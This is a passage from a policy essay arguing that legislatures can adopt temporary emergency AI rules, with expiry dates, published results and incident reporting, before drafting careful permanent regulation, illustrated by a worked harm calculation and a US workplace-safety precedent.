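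Some safeguards, however, take almost no time to add. Legislators need only one sentence each for an expiry date, a duty to publish results or a ban on immunity from lawsuits. Assigned auditors, public laboratories and tripartite negotiations take years to set up, but an urgent rule can start without them if it is temporary.

Suppose a careful rule would prevent 10 units of harm a year, and a hasty one only 8 because companies exploit its flaws. If a legislature spent six months drafting the careful rule with no rule in force, it would allow 4 units of harm that the hasty rule would have prevented. The careful rule would then prevent 2 more units a year than the hasty one, so the legislature would make up the loss only two and a half years after drafting began. It would do better to pass the hasty rule now and replace it with the careful one after six months, which would allow only 1 more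 unit of harm than having the careful rule from the start.

American workplace law has such a procedure. The federal safety agency can issue an emergency standard at once if workers face grave danger, and must then complete a permanent one within six months. Courts have blocked several of these standards. In 2022, the Supreme Court stopped one that required large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. An emergency AI rule would therefore need clear authority from the legislature.

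Legislators may also keep renewing the hasty rule, as Congress did with surveillance powers. They can reduce the damage by leaving out anything that restricts who may enter the market. An emergency rule could require frontier developers to switch on their monitoring during tests and to report break-ins within a day. It would not need a licence, an approved list of testers or a ban on open-weight models.
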